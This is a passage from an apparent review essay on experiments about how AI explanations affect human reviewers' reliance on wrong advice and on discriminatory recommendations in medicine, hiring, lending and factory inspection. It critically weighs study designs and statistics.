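| AI wrong, student's first choice right | 35.7% | 21.3% |
| AI wrong, student's first choice wrong | 4.9% | 3.6% |

Explanations added 6.3 points when the AI was right and took away 4.9 points when it was wrong. The students who lost most had chosen the right drug before the AI contradicted them. A law on human oversight relies on such people because they already disagree with the system for a good reason.

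However, the wrong advice itself caused much of the harm. Students whose first choice was right gave the correct drug only 35.7% of the time after wrong advice without an explanation. If an employer removed the explanations from such a system, reviewers would still give up correct judgements, though somewhat less often.

Explanations still raised the average by 3.3 points because the AI was right in most cases. If both effects stayed the same size, explanations would raise the average for any system that is right more than 44% of the time. But this calculation treats every mistake as equally harmful. If a mistake that follows wrong advice is more than about three and a half times as harmful as a mistake that right advice prevents, the explanations in this experiment did more harm than good. Accepting a fatigue monitor's wrong all-clear could easily be that harmful.

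The students were also more certain after wrong advice when it came with explanations. Khanna and colleagues measured certainty on a scale from 0.2 (points spread evenly over the five drugs) to 1 (all points on one drug). It averaged 0.84 without explanations and 0.886 with them.

Half the students in each group saw percentages, such as "70% medication B, 30% medication A", instead of a single recommendation. Khanna and colleagues expected the percentages to protect students from wrong advice, but concluded that they made the explanations more harmful. The loss from explanations was 6.6 points with percentages and 3.1 points without. This 3.5-point difference could easily be chance, because its standard error, calculated from the errors they report, is about 3.2. After wrong advice, students who saw explanations gave the correct drug 11.6% of the time with percentages and 7.3% with a single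 recommendation. Percentages may have helped because the correct drug was sometimes the AI's second choice.

This preprint gives the number of cases of wrong advice as 1,028 in one table and 1,156 in another, so its smaller differences may be unreliable. It also proposes hiding explanations from competent doctors, or whenever the AI is not very confident. The benefits of doing so were estimated by calculation, not tested in the experiment. An employer could hide explanations only from reviewers, because a worker's legal right to an explanation does not depend on how confident the software was.

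### True reasons for a wrong conclusion

An explanation can mislead even if every fact in it is correct. *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 85 doctors and medical students who were trained to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each participant judged 80 X-rays with help from an AI system that was right 70% of the time. They saw 20 X-rays in each of four conditions: the AI's suggestion alone, with a heat map of the relevant areas, with a written explanation, or with both. Three experienced radiologists had rated how much correct information each explanation contained.

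When the AI was wrong, people who saw only the written explanation were 7.3 percentage points less accurate than people who saw both kinds, and 6.2 points less accurate than people who saw only the heat map. People were most likely to agree with a wrong suggestion when they saw an explanation the radiologists rated highly, about 10 points more likely than if they had seen no explanation. In one case, the AI wrongly suggested bleeding in the lungs, and its description contained enough correct detail for people to believe it.

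The warehouse's accurate attribution could make the wrong warning look sound in the same way.

Poor explanations could be useful for the same reason. When the AI was wrong and its explanation was visibly bad, people were more likely to notice the mistake, at least if the explanation included a heat map. But when the AI was right, a bad explanation could put them off correct advice. People used the quality of the explanation as evidence about the advice, which helped only when the explanation was as good or bad as the advice.

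In the X-ray experiment, explanations of wrong advice generally contained much less correct information than explanations of right advice. This difference could help people spot wrong advice, whereas the theory behind the medical-student experiment assumes that a language model's reasons are equally convincing whether it is right or wrong. But people made least use of the difference when the explanations were written text. The X-ray model was also much less fluent than GPT-4o, and a more fluent model may leave fewer visible mistakes.

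Participants liked the written explanations best. They also thought the system with heat maps was 17% less accurate than the one with text, although both used the same underlying model. An employer who chooses a product by asking reviewers which explanations they find helpful could therefore pick the one that leads to the most overreliance. People also took longer with explanations, spending 43 seconds on an X-ray with both kinds and 36 seconds with none, which would add about two hours over a thousand decisions.

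When Kayser and colleagues combined the results for all X-rays, with both right and wrong advice, they found no significant difference between the four conditions. Reporting only this combined result would have hidden the findings above.

### More persuasive language, no better decisions

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, asked 320 people on an online platform to judge 20 cases each. Half the participants predicted whether a person earned more than a certain income, and half whether a pupil would pass a course. They saw GPT-4o's predictions, which were right about 70% of the time, either alone or with a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation written by a language model. After each case, they learned whether their answer was correct.

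Accuracy did not change significantly in any condition, although the researchers had expected more persuasive language to reduce it. People followed the AI significantly more often with neutral explanations than with no explanation. The result for the persuasive version was borderline, and the extremely persuasive version had no clear effect, perhaps because people found it exaggerated.

If an AI is right 70% of the time, following it more often should improve accuracy, unless the increase is largely in following its mistakes, as appears to have happened here. When Marusich and colleagues separated right from wrong predictions, they found that people given explanations followed wrong predictions more often, and that this accounted for much of the overall increase in following the AI. They had not planned this analysis, so it is weaker evidence than the medical students' results. But the finding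 is similar, even though the tasks were different and the participants had no special knowledge of them.

These results suggest that asking for a neutral tone isn't a sufficient safeguard. A vendor could remove every emotional phrase from a recruiting tool's explanations and still increase overreliance, because the version people followed most was a plain, reasonable paragraph.

### Trust and responsibility in a car-price task

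In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues tested feature attributions on 200 people recruited online in 2025. Participants judged whether each of twelve cars was worth more or less than $15,000, saw the AI's answer, and could then change their own. About half also saw a SHAP explanation. The model was originally 98% accurate, but the researchers altered some of its input data so that it was right only half the time.

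On average, people switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 1.0 of the twelve cases, and from a wrong answer to a right one in 0.6. The explanations made little difference. Their correlation with switches from right to wrong was 0.105, or about 0.3 more such switches per person. In a sample of this size, chance alone would produce a correlation at least this strong, in either direction, about one time in seven.

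The paper's larger claim, about how explanations affect people's thinking, relies on a questionnaire. Participants given explanations found the system more transparent. Those who found it more transparent also considered it more competent and more responsible for the outcome, and people who held those views made more wrong switches. But among people with similar views on its competence and responsibility, those who found it more transparent made fewer wrong switches. Matschak and colleagues conclude that explanations both encourage and undermine scrutiny.

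This is plausible, and it describes a real danger for workplaces. A supervisor who thinks "the system has given its reasons" may feel that a warning is the system's decision and not his. But participants filled in the questionnaire after the task, so someone who had followed the AI several times may have called it competent because they had followed it. The paper also stresses that these mechanisms affected wrong switches and not right ones, yet the overall association with transparency was almost identical for both (0.173 and 0.174). The experiment gives a good reason to measure feelings of responsibility in workplaces, but it does not establish that explanations caused more errors.

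### When explanations do help

The best-supported condition for explanations to help people reject wrong advice is that they make the advice easier to check. *Don't Be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2025) reports, in its review of earlier work, that Vasconcelos, Jörke and others (2023) found that explanations could reduce overreliance, and argued that people check advice if checking is less of a burden to them than the mistake it might prevent. An explanation therefore has to make checking easier, which is close to Fok and Weld's theory.

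This also helps explain the medical students' results. The AI's paragraph referred to blood values that were already in the case description. Students had to know the treatment rules to decide whether those values favoured one drug over another, and students who knew the rules had less need of the paragraph.

The combination of text and heat map in the X-ray experiment probably worked for a similar reason. When the quality of the explanation matched that of the advice, the combination improved accuracy over no explanation by 4.3 or 6.3 points (the paper gives both figures). The text gave the AI's reported finding and the map showed where to look, so a reviewer could compare them with each other and with the image. In an employment system, the equivalent might be "no forklift licence found" next to the page of the application where the software had looked for it.

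Another approach is to make people commit to a judgement before they see the advice. Buçinca and others reported in 2021 that such designs can reduce overreliance, and Matschak and colleagues recommend them as a safeguard. In the newer experiments, the medical students recorded their own estimates before every piece of advice, and the participants in the car-price task gave their own answer first. Both groups still abandoned correct judgements when a confident system disagreed, so committing first was not enough. It may have prevented some mistakes, but neither experiment had a comparison group that skipped this step.

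Perhaps the design would work better if people also had to give a reason for changing their minds. A supervisor who had written "she was working, the conveyor stopped" would then have to say what in the explanation answered that point. Matschak and colleagues similarly suggest that users should justify accepting an explanation that changes their initial judgement, but they did not test this.

Incorrect explanations can also harm performance when the advice is correct. Spitzer and colleagues asked 160 people to classify buildings by architectural style. Some had no AI, some had advice alone, and some had advice with either correct or incorrect explanations. People who received incorrect explanations of correct advice did worse while they had the AI. They also did worse afterwards, when they classified buildings alone, because they had learned the wrong way to tell the styles apart.

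This qualifies Fok and Weld's view that even an invented explanation is useful if it helps someone check the answer. Suppose a language model correctly recommends a warning but adds, without basis, that long gaps between scans are a sign of low motivation. The supervisor makes no mistake that day, but he may remember the rule and later apply it to a worker whose scanner is broken.

Some experiments do find a clear benefit. Marusich and colleagues cite one by Leichtmann and others (2024), in which explanations helped visitors to an art festival make better decisions about which mushrooms to pick. This one result is compatible with the theory that explanations help when people can check the advice, because anyone with a field guide's description can compare it with the mushroom in the picture. The type of task may also matter more than whether there is an explanation.

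### A plain warning that the AI makes mistakes

Warnings are much easier to provide than explanations. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) asked people to classify images of invented tissue samples by whether they contained more dark or more light cells. People who worked alone rarely made mistakes. An AI system gave advice on 60 samples and was consistently wrong about the ten that were of one type. Participants then classified 25 more samples without the AI.

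In an experiment with 175 students, some were told beforehand that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, some were told that 80% were correct, and some were told nothing about its accuracy. Another experiment, with 198 people recruited online, used a general message that AI can be biased and make mistakes. The table shows how often people misclassified the type of sample that the AI always got wrong.

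| Message | Errors with the AI's advice | Errors after the AI was off |
|---|---|---|
| Students: no information about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| Students: "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| Students: "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| Online: no warning | about 30% | about 28% |
| Online: general warning | 17% | about 14% |

The general warning significantly reduced errors. Among the students, the clearest difference was between the "20% wrong" group and the group given no information, in the second half of the period with advice. The difference between "20% wrong" and "80% correct" was not significant, so these results only weakly support the common advice to state error rates instead of accuracy rates. The messages did not make the students less accurate where the AI was right.

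A separate concern is that people learned the AI's mistake and kept making it after the AI was turned off. A recruiter who has spent a year approving a tool's rejections of applicants with career gaps might keep rejecting such applicants on her own after her employer replaces the tool. If so, comparing her decisions with the tool's would be a poor test of the tool, because she would have learned to agree with it.

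The warnings reduced these effects but did not eliminate them. In a third experiment, people who had both the AI and a warning still made more errors than people who had no AI, so the safest design for this task was to provide no AI advice.

Vicente and Matute did not test explanations, so their results cannot show whether warnings work better. Their task also suited warnings better than the other task did, because people who looked closely could see for themselves that a sample had more light cells than dark ones. A warning can prompt people to check advice, but it gives them no evidence to check it against, so it would not help the warehouse supervisor find the scanner fault on his screen.

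It is also uncertain how long a warning's effect lasts. Participants read it once, before a task that took about 14 minutes. People may stop noticing a message that appears above every recommendation for a year. Marusich and colleagues report that permanent disclaimers had some success in an experiment by Bo and others (2025), while other measures against overreliance also slowed people down. However, that experiment did not test disclaimers over a year of work either.

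Employers could sensibly combine a specific warning with something to check, though none of these experiments tested such a message. For example, "This scanner model lost its connection on 4% of shifts last month; compare the packing record" would give the supervisor a reason to doubt the score and a way to check it.

### How closely participants resemble managers

The participants in these experiments range from people who had never priced a used car to doctors reading X-rays. The doctors and medical students are the better comparison for managers because they were using relevant training, but that training did not reliably protect them from wrong advice. Older research also found this. Vicente and Matute cite a 2021 study by Jacobs and others, in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients described to them, among the evidence that wrong AI advice leads to mistakes in healthcare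 as well.

Nearly all participants had little at stake. Marusich and colleagues paid theirs $5. The medical students earned about $15, several times the local hourly minimum wage, and their accuracy also determined a donation to patients. Kayser and colleagues doubled the pay of the best-performing fifth. No participant had to face a worker who had lost her bonus. A manager who expects to do that may read an explanation more carefully, or may be glad to be able to blame the system. Matschak and colleagues' findings on responsibility suggest that the second reaction is a serious possibility, but only a study of real managers could show which is more common.

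Participants could also reject any recommendation without asking permission or explaining themselves to colleagues. The recruiting director whom Lee and colleagues interviewed worked in a team where people had to defend disagreeing with a recommendation but not agreeing with it. Laboratory participants accepted wrong advice even though they faced no penalty for rejecting it, so overreliance would probably be higher in a workplace that penalises overrides than in these experiments.

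Deadlines may have a similar effect. In the experiments, doctors spent around 40 seconds on each X-ray, and people took a little over a minute per car. A supervisor with 60 recommendations to approve before the shift ends has an incentive to skip the explanations. If he did, they could not help or mislead him, and his decisions would resemble those of the groups who saw only the advice.

The AI was also wrong far more often than most employers would tolerate. It erred in about 17% of cases in the tissue experiments, around 30% in the medical ones and 50% in the car-price task. Research on vigilance suggests that people stay more alert when they meet errors often. If so, the experiments overstate the share of errors a manager would catch in a system that is wrong once in 200 cases. None of the experiments lasted long enough to show what happens after months of correct recommendations.

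The experiments may underrate explanations in one respect, because participants could know only what was on the screen. They had no memory of the patient, the pupil or the car, and nobody to ask. A supervisor may remember the stopped conveyor or can ask the worker about it, and an explanation could prompt them to use that knowledge. The experiments could not show this benefit.

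## Hiring experiments: do explanations expose discrimination?

In the experiments on drug choice and car prices, each recommendation was right or wrong on its own, but discrimination is often visible only across many decisions. A recruiter might notice it if the explanation shows that gender affected a recommendation, or if she keeps track of whom the system recommends.

The explanations in the hiring experiments ranged from a minus sign next to the word "female" to a remark about education that was unrelated to the real reason for the decision.

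### A minus sign next to "female"

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran the largest of these experiments. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had 1,411 HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany each choose between two applicants twelve times. The applicants were real people who had done a task beforehand. In the hiring version, they had spent five minutes adding up sets of four numbers, and the HR professionals earned more if the person they hired had solved more sums. The bankers' pay depended on how much money their borrower gave back.

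About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third had advice from a "fair" AI, which did not use gender or nationality. The rest had advice from a "generic" AI, which used both, strongly favouring men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. Everyone with an AI saw a grade for each characteristic of each applicant, calculated with LIME. The table below shows one of the paper's examples. Its last column adds a point for each plus and subtracts one for each minus, which only roughly reflects the real weights.

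| | Applicant A | Applicant B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Male, + + | Female, − − | 4 |
| Age | 18–34, + | 35–54, = | 1 |
| Nationality | German, + | Italian, − | 2 |
| Education | Middle, = | Low, = | 0 |
| Income | High, + + | High, + + | 0 |
| Interview | Low, − | Low, − | 0 |
| Overall grade | + | − | |

Gender and nationality account for 6 of A's 7 points. A recruiter who ignored those two rows would see almost no difference between the applicants. The researchers also explicitly warned everyone with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

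The professionals were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one. They followed neither closely, choosing the better-graded applicant only about 55% of the time even when the overall grades were two steps apart. But this small influence changed who got chosen. Professionals who decided alone favoured women over otherwise similar men. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI it became a preference for men. The generic AI also shifted choices against Italians.

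EU Policy Lab's news summary, *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), correctly says that the fair AI reduced gender bias, but the bias it reduced favoured women.

The professionals had a financial reason to accept the discrimination. Most would have earned significantly more by always following either AI than they did by choosing for themselves. In the hiring version, the generic model was 91.3% accurate and the fair model 84.5%, although Gaudeul and colleagues did not check these figures on separate test data. Anyone who disregarded the gender row could therefore expect to earn less. This makes the experiment more realistic, since employers also buy such software to find productive staff. But it means that following the generic AI was sometimes a profitable decision rather than an oversight.

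The experiment cannot show whether the explanations helped, because both groups with an AI had them. Perhaps people would have followed the generic AI far more often if they had seen only the overall grade. In the experiment, oversight by professionals who had both an explanation and a warning did not prevent discrimination.

### A reason that had nothing to do with the decision

Few vendors would let an explanation show that being female counted against a candidate. *When Bias Backfires* (Kuhl and Bush, 2025) compared advice accompanied by an explanation that never mentioned gender with the same advice without an explanation.

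Participants recruited online acted as hiring managers. They chose one candidate from each of 60 pairs, the first 20 without AI advice, the next 20 with it and the last 20 without it. Each profile had scores for experience, references, soft skills and education, and an AI-generated photo, which was the only indication of gender. Of the 20 pairs with advice, 14 had a man and a woman. For about half the participants, the AI recommended the man in all 14, and for the others it always recommended the woman. About half of each group also saw a counterfactual, such as "If candidate B's Education had been higher, I would have recommended candidate B."

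This was untrue. In mixed pairs the software chose by gender alone, so a better education score would have changed nothing. An accurate counterfactual would have been "if candidate B had been a man". The researchers gave the false explanation to control what participants saw, but commercial software could hide the role of gender without saying anything false. If its designer allows only counterfactuals that applicants can act on, gender will never appear in one.

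Of the 294 participants who passed the quality checks, 8 mentioned a systematic bias when asked whether they had noticed anything about the tool. The question was optional and very general, so a few more may have noticed one without saying so. But 51 people tried to work out the AI's rule, suggesting, for example, that it preferred education or the candidate on the left.

Participants had the evidence of bias on their screens. The AI recommended the man in all 14 mixed pairs, which would happen about once in 16,000 attempts if it were equally likely to recommend either candidate. Participants could have found the bias in ten minutes by tallying the recommendations, but evidently almost nobody thought to do so.

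Participants followed the advice 63% to 75% of the time, depending on the group. The counterfactuals made no significant difference (p = .123; chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in eight).

The counterfactuals did seem to affect people's decisions after the AI was gone. Kuhl and Bush compared decisions before and after the advice, using only pairs with equal total scores. People who had received advice without explanations now leaned towards the gender the AI had favoured, much as people in the tissue experiments kept making the AI's mistake. People who had seen counterfactuals leaned towards the other gender. This difference is unlikely to be chance (p = .003), but it comes from a subsample of 130 people, with 31 to 37 in each of the four groups.

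Kuhl and Bush suggest that the explanations may have made people dimly aware of the bias, so that they reacted against it. This is possible, but people with counterfactuals did not resist the advice while they were getting it, which is odd if they sensed the bias. A recruiter who marks down men because her old software marked down women is also still discriminating. I want to see this result repeated before anyone relies on counterfactuals to protect recruiters from bias.

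### Suspicious words and innocent ones

Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022) varied what the explanation showed but kept the AI's advice the same in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*. They asked 600 people recruited online to read 14 short biographies and decide whether each person was a professor or a teacher. Recruiters use similar software to find candidates on the internet, and a professor whom it labels a teacher may never hear about a suitable job.

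One group saw only the AI's answer. The other two also saw LIME highlights of the words that had influenced it most. One of these groups saw highlighted task words, such as "research" and "students", and the other saw highlighted words associated with gender, such as "she" and "husband". The researchers had trained a separate model on each vocabulary and picked biographies on which both models agreed, so the highlights were genuine. Eight of the 14 answers were right. The six wrong answers all matched the stereotype, labelling three female professors as teachers and three male teachers as professors.

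People overrode the AI 4.5 percentage points more often when its explanations showed gendered words than when they showed task words, according to Gallaga's University of Texas summary, *When Should Humans Override AI?* But they were no better at choosing which answers to override. They were right 59.5% of the time without explanations, 56.9% with task words and 58.0% with gendered words, and these differences could easily be due to chance. Someone who accepted every answer would have been right 57% of the time.

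The gendered words made people more willing to override the AI but no better at spotting its errors. Participants who considered the AI least fair overrode 52% of its answers, and those who considered it fairest overrode 31%. Among people who saw gendered words, as perceived fairness fell, correct and incorrect overrides increased at about the same rate.

The extra overrides did make the errors more equal. Without explanations, people mislabelled 41.3% of the women professors as teachers, but only 21.9% of the men professors. Explanations that showed gendered words halved this gap, from 19.3 to 9.7 points. People mislabelled fewer women professors but more men professors. This is an improvement if fairness means that men and women bear errors equally, but it also means a man could lose an interview because the word "he" in his biography made a recruiter suspicious.

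Participants apparently assumed that the AI was biased against women, and in this experiment they were right, but real recruiters who assume the same may be wrong. *Invisible Filters* (2025) cites a study by Wilson and Caliskan in which language models that screened CVs disadvantaged Black and female-associated names. Karvonen and Marks, however, found that models favoured Black and female candidates. A recruiter who used such a model and corrected for an assumed bias against these candidates would make its actual bias worse.

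The explanations using task words are more worrying because they widened the gap between men and women compared with giving no explanations. People also rated the AI as fairer with task words (3.5 out of 5) than with gendered words (2.5), even though both groups received the same advice with the same errors. An employer could therefore replace a model that uses "she" with one that uses "students" and get fewer objections from its recruiters without changing any recommendations.

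### When the clue is a women's college

Recruiters may also see the input that reveals the bias and fail to recognise it. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2023) studied this with loans instead of jobs. Its 350 participants, again recruited online, predicted whether borrowers would repay on time. Some saw profiles that included the borrower's gender, and the model penalised women directly. Others saw profiles that included the borrower's university, and the model penalised graduates of women's colleges. Some participants were shown a bar chart of how much each input had affected the prediction, and some were shown only the prediction.

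People were more likely to recognise that the model was unfair when the chart included gender, but not when it included the proxy. One participant restated the model's bias in their own words, writing that an applicant from a women's college "didn't go to a good college".

But in both cases, the chart led people to approve fewer women. Approvals of men did not change significantly, so the decisions became less equal. Even people who had seen the gender bar and called the model unfair were more influenced by it than people who had seen no explanation.

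After participants had judged ten borrowers, the researchers told them about the bias. The model had predicted on-time repayment for 40% of the women and 60% of the men, a ratio of 0.67. US discrimination law treats a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. Some participants in the college version also learned which colleges were associated with women. Participants then judged ten more borrowers.

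| What participants had | Recognised the proxy bias more often | Made more equal decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Bar chart alone, compared with no chart | No | No, less equal |
| Both disclosures, without the chart | Yes | No significant change |
| Both disclosures, with the chart | Yes | Yes |
| Chart and both disclosures, compared with neither | Yes | No significant change |

The last two rows have different starting points, so they don't contradict each other. People with the chart began with less equal decisions, and the disclosures brought them back roughly to where people without a chart had started. An employer who adds both the chart and the disclosures to its software might therefore inform its reviewers better without changing their decisions. The disclosures always came in the second half, so practice could explain some of the improvement.

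Goyal and colleagues cite a study by Wang and others in which explanations made people's decisions less fair even after the AI and its explanations had been removed. Kuhl and Bush found the opposite, which is another reason to be careful with their result.

### A chart of the model's bias

All the explanations so far concerned one applicant at a time. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, instead showed people how biased the model was overall. The 48 participants, who had no professional training in the task, decided whether to grant prisoners parole rather than whom to hire. They did this alone, with an AI's recommendation, and with a recommendation plus a chart showing which ethnic group the model favoured, by how much, and how much each input contributed.

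Daish and colleagues report that decisions were significantly fairer with the chart than when people decided alone. They measured fairness mostly by gaps, such as the difference between a participant's accuracy for Black and for white prisoners. However, participants made 8 decisions alone, 16 with the AI and 32 with the chart. Such gaps shrink as the number of decisions grows, because someone who judges only four Black and four white prisoners will often do better with one group by luck.

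The last column shows the average gap that luck alone would produce if a participant had no bias and was right 60% of the time for everyone, which is about the accuracy people achieved.

| Condition | Decisions | Accuracy gap by sex | Accuracy gap by ethnicity | Gap expected from luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 8 | 24.5 points | 26.6 points | 27 points |
| With AI | 16 | 17.2 points | 16.7 points | 19 points |
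| With AI and chart | 32 | 11.0 points | 11.1 points | 14 points |

Luck could account for the whole improvement. Daish and colleagues say that a simulation before the study found that the unequal numbers had no significant effect, but the figures above make that hard to accept. The experiment is weak evidence that the chart made anyone fairer until somebody repeats it with equal numbers of decisions.

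The chart did not clearly reduce automation bias. Participants agreed with the AI 58.9% of the time without the chart and 56.6% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. Overall accuracy stayed at about 60%. Participants rated the system's usability at 65 out of 100 with the chart, compared with 73 for the AI alone and 76 for no AI.

The researchers also invented the bias in the charts, generating it with random numbers, while the recommendations treated all groups equally. This let them closely control what participants saw, but it meant there was no actual discrimination to correct. Such a chart might work better with a biased model, because the chart would then contain useful information.

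### What a reviewer would have to see

People recognised bias most readily when the explanation showed the protected trait itself, as with the gender bar in the loan experiment. When it showed a proxy, they also needed to know which trait the proxy stood for. The person who configures the software would therefore have to add, for instance, that most of the applicants with career gaps are mothers.

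When the explanation contains neither the trait nor a recognisable proxy, the reviewer needs to compare the model's output for different groups. *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (Born, Curhan and Bowles, 2026) compared the negotiation advice that language models gave to male and female job candidates. The models recommended lower salary targets to women. They also gave more priority to flexibility and caregiving for women, and to pay and advancement for men. A woman who receives such advice may find it thoughtful, because she never sees what the same model would have given a man.

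Software could give recruiters a comparison by showing a running count, which Kuhl and Bush's participants did not keep: "In your last 14 pairs of a man and a woman, the system recommended the man 14 times." None of these experiments tested such a count. It would probably expose an extreme bias quickly, but not a small one. If a system accepts 50% of men and 45% of equally qualified women, an auditor needs about 1,600 applicants of each sex for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few recruiters see that many in a year, so the employer has to do the counting.

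### Noticing the bias and still following it

The loan experiment suggests that people who notice bias may still go along with it partly because they don't know what the decision would have been without it. Many participants wrote that they were ignoring gender, but to do that properly they would have had to remove its bar from the chart and add up the rest. At least one participant agreed with a rejection even though the remaining bars favoured the applicant. The software could do this sum for them. If an applicant scores 56, needs 60 and lost 6 points for a career gap, the screen could show "62 without the career gap".

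Other participants trusted the model more than their own objections. One wrote, "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to". A better chart would not have changed this participant's mind, because they had already accepted that the AI might be discriminating.

Professionals also have their employer to consider. Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed 13 volunteers from their experiment, who saw their role as representing the company. None expressed any willingness to challenge its guidelines, and when the company's interests conflicted with their own idea of fairness, they put the company first. The sample is too small to show how common this is, but it fits what the professionals did when the discriminatory choice paid better.

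The same interviewees asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI and for feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. Employers can provide both. With a rule such as "if removing the career gap would change the result, invite the applicant", a recruiter would know what to do with the explanation and would not have to choose between her own sense of fairness and the company's wishes.

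## Trials in working organisations, from innovation screening to factory inspection

The HR professionals in the European Commission's experiment chose between strangers who had added up numbers for five minutes. A few other experiments are closer to ordinary work because participants judged real start-up applications, circuit boards or X-rays, and many of them do this as part of their job. The two most informative trials seem to contradict each other on whether explanations help.

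### Screening start-ups

MIT Solve, a programme at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that supports social enterprises, received over 2,200 applications in 2024. Its staff usually reject about half before outside judges see them. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) had 228 people screen 48 applications to a health challenge, making 3,002 decisions in total. Each person worked under two of three conditions: no AI advice, a GPT-4 recommendation to pass or reject the application, or a recommendation with written reasons. A timer was set to two and a half minutes per application.

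Many of the participants were not the experienced evaluators that Wright (2026) describes in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*. According to an earlier version of the paper, *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, 72 were staff, judges or affiliates of MIT Solve, 113 were undergraduates on a data-analytics course, and 43 were students and recent graduates from a leadership programme. The reasons affected experts and non-experts in broadly similar ways.

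Screeners applied five criteria. MIT Solve's staff considered three of them factual, such as whether the applicant had at least a prototype. The other two required judgement about whether the application was complete, appropriate and intelligible, and whether it was good enough to deserve a reviewer's time. Recruiters similarly check facts, such as whether someone has a forklift licence, and judge whether that person is worth interviewing. The table uses the earlier version's results.

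| | No AI advice | Advice alone | Advice with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI, all applications | 54% | 73% | 75% |
| Agreed when the AI recommended passing | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Agreed when the AI rejected on a factual criterion | 59% | 82% | 79% |
| Agreed when the AI rejected on a matter of judgement | 24% | 44% | 56% |
| Passed the application | 68% | 62% | 57% |

The paper's best-known figure is that screeners with AI were 19% more likely to agree with its recommendations. This presumably means 19 percentage points, since agreement rose from 54% to 73%, and it measures the effect of having AI advice at all. Adding reasons raised overall agreement by only two more points. But when the AI rejected an application on a matter of judgement, reasons raised agreement by 12 points, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = .006).

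### Good applications that people stopped rescuing

The researchers compared people's decisions with ratings by independent experts to find out whether people were right to agree with the AI. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a consultancy's blog post, says that four experts provided the ratings. The latest version of the paper finds that, by this measure, the AI's advice improved decisions when given alone but not when given with reasons. Wright quotes it as saying that reasons substantially increased false negatives, which here are applications that screeners rejected but the experts would have passed. Reasons also suppressed "productive overrides", in which a person correctly rejects the AI's advice.

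Charles Ayoubi, one of the researchers, gave the size of this effect in ESSEC Knowledge's podcast *The Human-AI Oversight Paradox*. When the AI wrongly rejected a good application, screeners who saw only the recommendation overrode it 80% of the time, compared with 40% for those who also saw reasons. The share of these applications that screeners wrongly rejected therefore tripled, from 20% to 60%.

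This large effect probably comes from very few applications. The AI rejected 28 of the 48, and across those 28, reasons lowered the override rate by 5 to 9 points, depending on which of the earlier version's figures are used. If reasons did not change how often people overrode the AI's correct rejections, a 40-point fall on four to six applications would account for the whole change. About 21 people judged each application in each condition, so the percentages are based on more than a handful of decisions. But a persuasive paragraph about one unusual start-up could still shift them considerably, and another set of applications might give a much smaller effect.

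The versions of the paper also differ on whether AI advice with reasons is better than no AI. The 2025 version reports that people screened better with AI advice than alone, whether or not the advice included reasons. The latest version reports an improvement only for advice without reasons. In all versions, adding reasons to the recommendation did not improve screening.

The experts' ratings are a reasonable standard, but they are opinions about quality, not a record of which start-ups succeeded. The researchers also set the AI to reject any application that scored below 75% on any criterion, because MIT Solve wanted to screen out more than half of the applications. They describe this threshold as somewhat arbitrary. With a lower one, people would have had fewer wrong rejections to catch, but perhaps more weak applications to reject themselves.

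For an employer, the direction of the error matters as much as its size. A recruiter who invites a weak applicant will probably find out at the interview, but one who rejects a strong applicant because of the system's well-written explanation may never find out. Her records will show her and the system agreeing closely.

### Reading the reasons instead of the evidence

The latest version attributes this to people reading the persuasive text instead of checking the application. Time pressure makes this plausible. GPT-4 wrote about 200 words for each criterion, so a screener reading at 240 words a minute would need over four minutes to read all five sets of reasons, well over the time limit. Reading just two would leave less than a minute for the application.

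The researchers also recorded mouse clicks. When the AI rejected an application on factual grounds and gave reasons, people who clicked more were more likely to override it. Checking may have led people to disagree, but people who already disagreed may equally have gone looking for evidence. The researchers did not assign anyone to click more, so we cannot tell from the data which came first.

*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) tested a prototype that advises on hospital rosters, making it one of the few experiments on a system that manages employees. Participants liked the explanations, and four linked them to greater trust or willingness to act on the advice. But the explanations did not significantly change how much advice participants accepted or how confident they were. Eye tracking showed that the explanations drew participants' gaze away from the shift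 plan, which was the evidence for the decision.

The study suggests that the explanations were not salient or concise enough to affect decisions. They may not have been concise, but they were evidently salient enough to draw attention away from the plan. A shorter explanation might leave people more time to examine the plan, or it might persuade them faster. The prototype's designers could test this by putting a mistake in the plan, such as a nurse with too little rest between two shifts, and counting how many people notice it with each version of the explanation.

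### Inspecting circuit boards

Explanations clearly helped at a Siemens factory in Zug, Switzerland. Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, asked 48 employees with an average of almost 14 years' experience to inspect images of 200 circuit boards. Twenty-eight of the boards had a defect, such as a missing or wrong component. Each employee had 35 minutes and a reference image of a faultless board.

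All the workers saw an AI's quality score from 0 to 100, and knew that a score below 90 suggested a defect and that the AI could be wrong. About half, chosen at random, also saw a heat map marking where the AI suspected the defect. The heat map raised the share of defects that workers found from 82.0% to 93.0%. Workers with the heat map overruled 96.9% of the AI's wrong outputs, and those with only the score overruled 86.4%. Both differences are statistically significant.

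The paper gives averages as percentages. Converted into boards per worker, they show more clearly what changed:

| Average over 200 boards | AI alone | Workers with the score | Workers with score and heat map |
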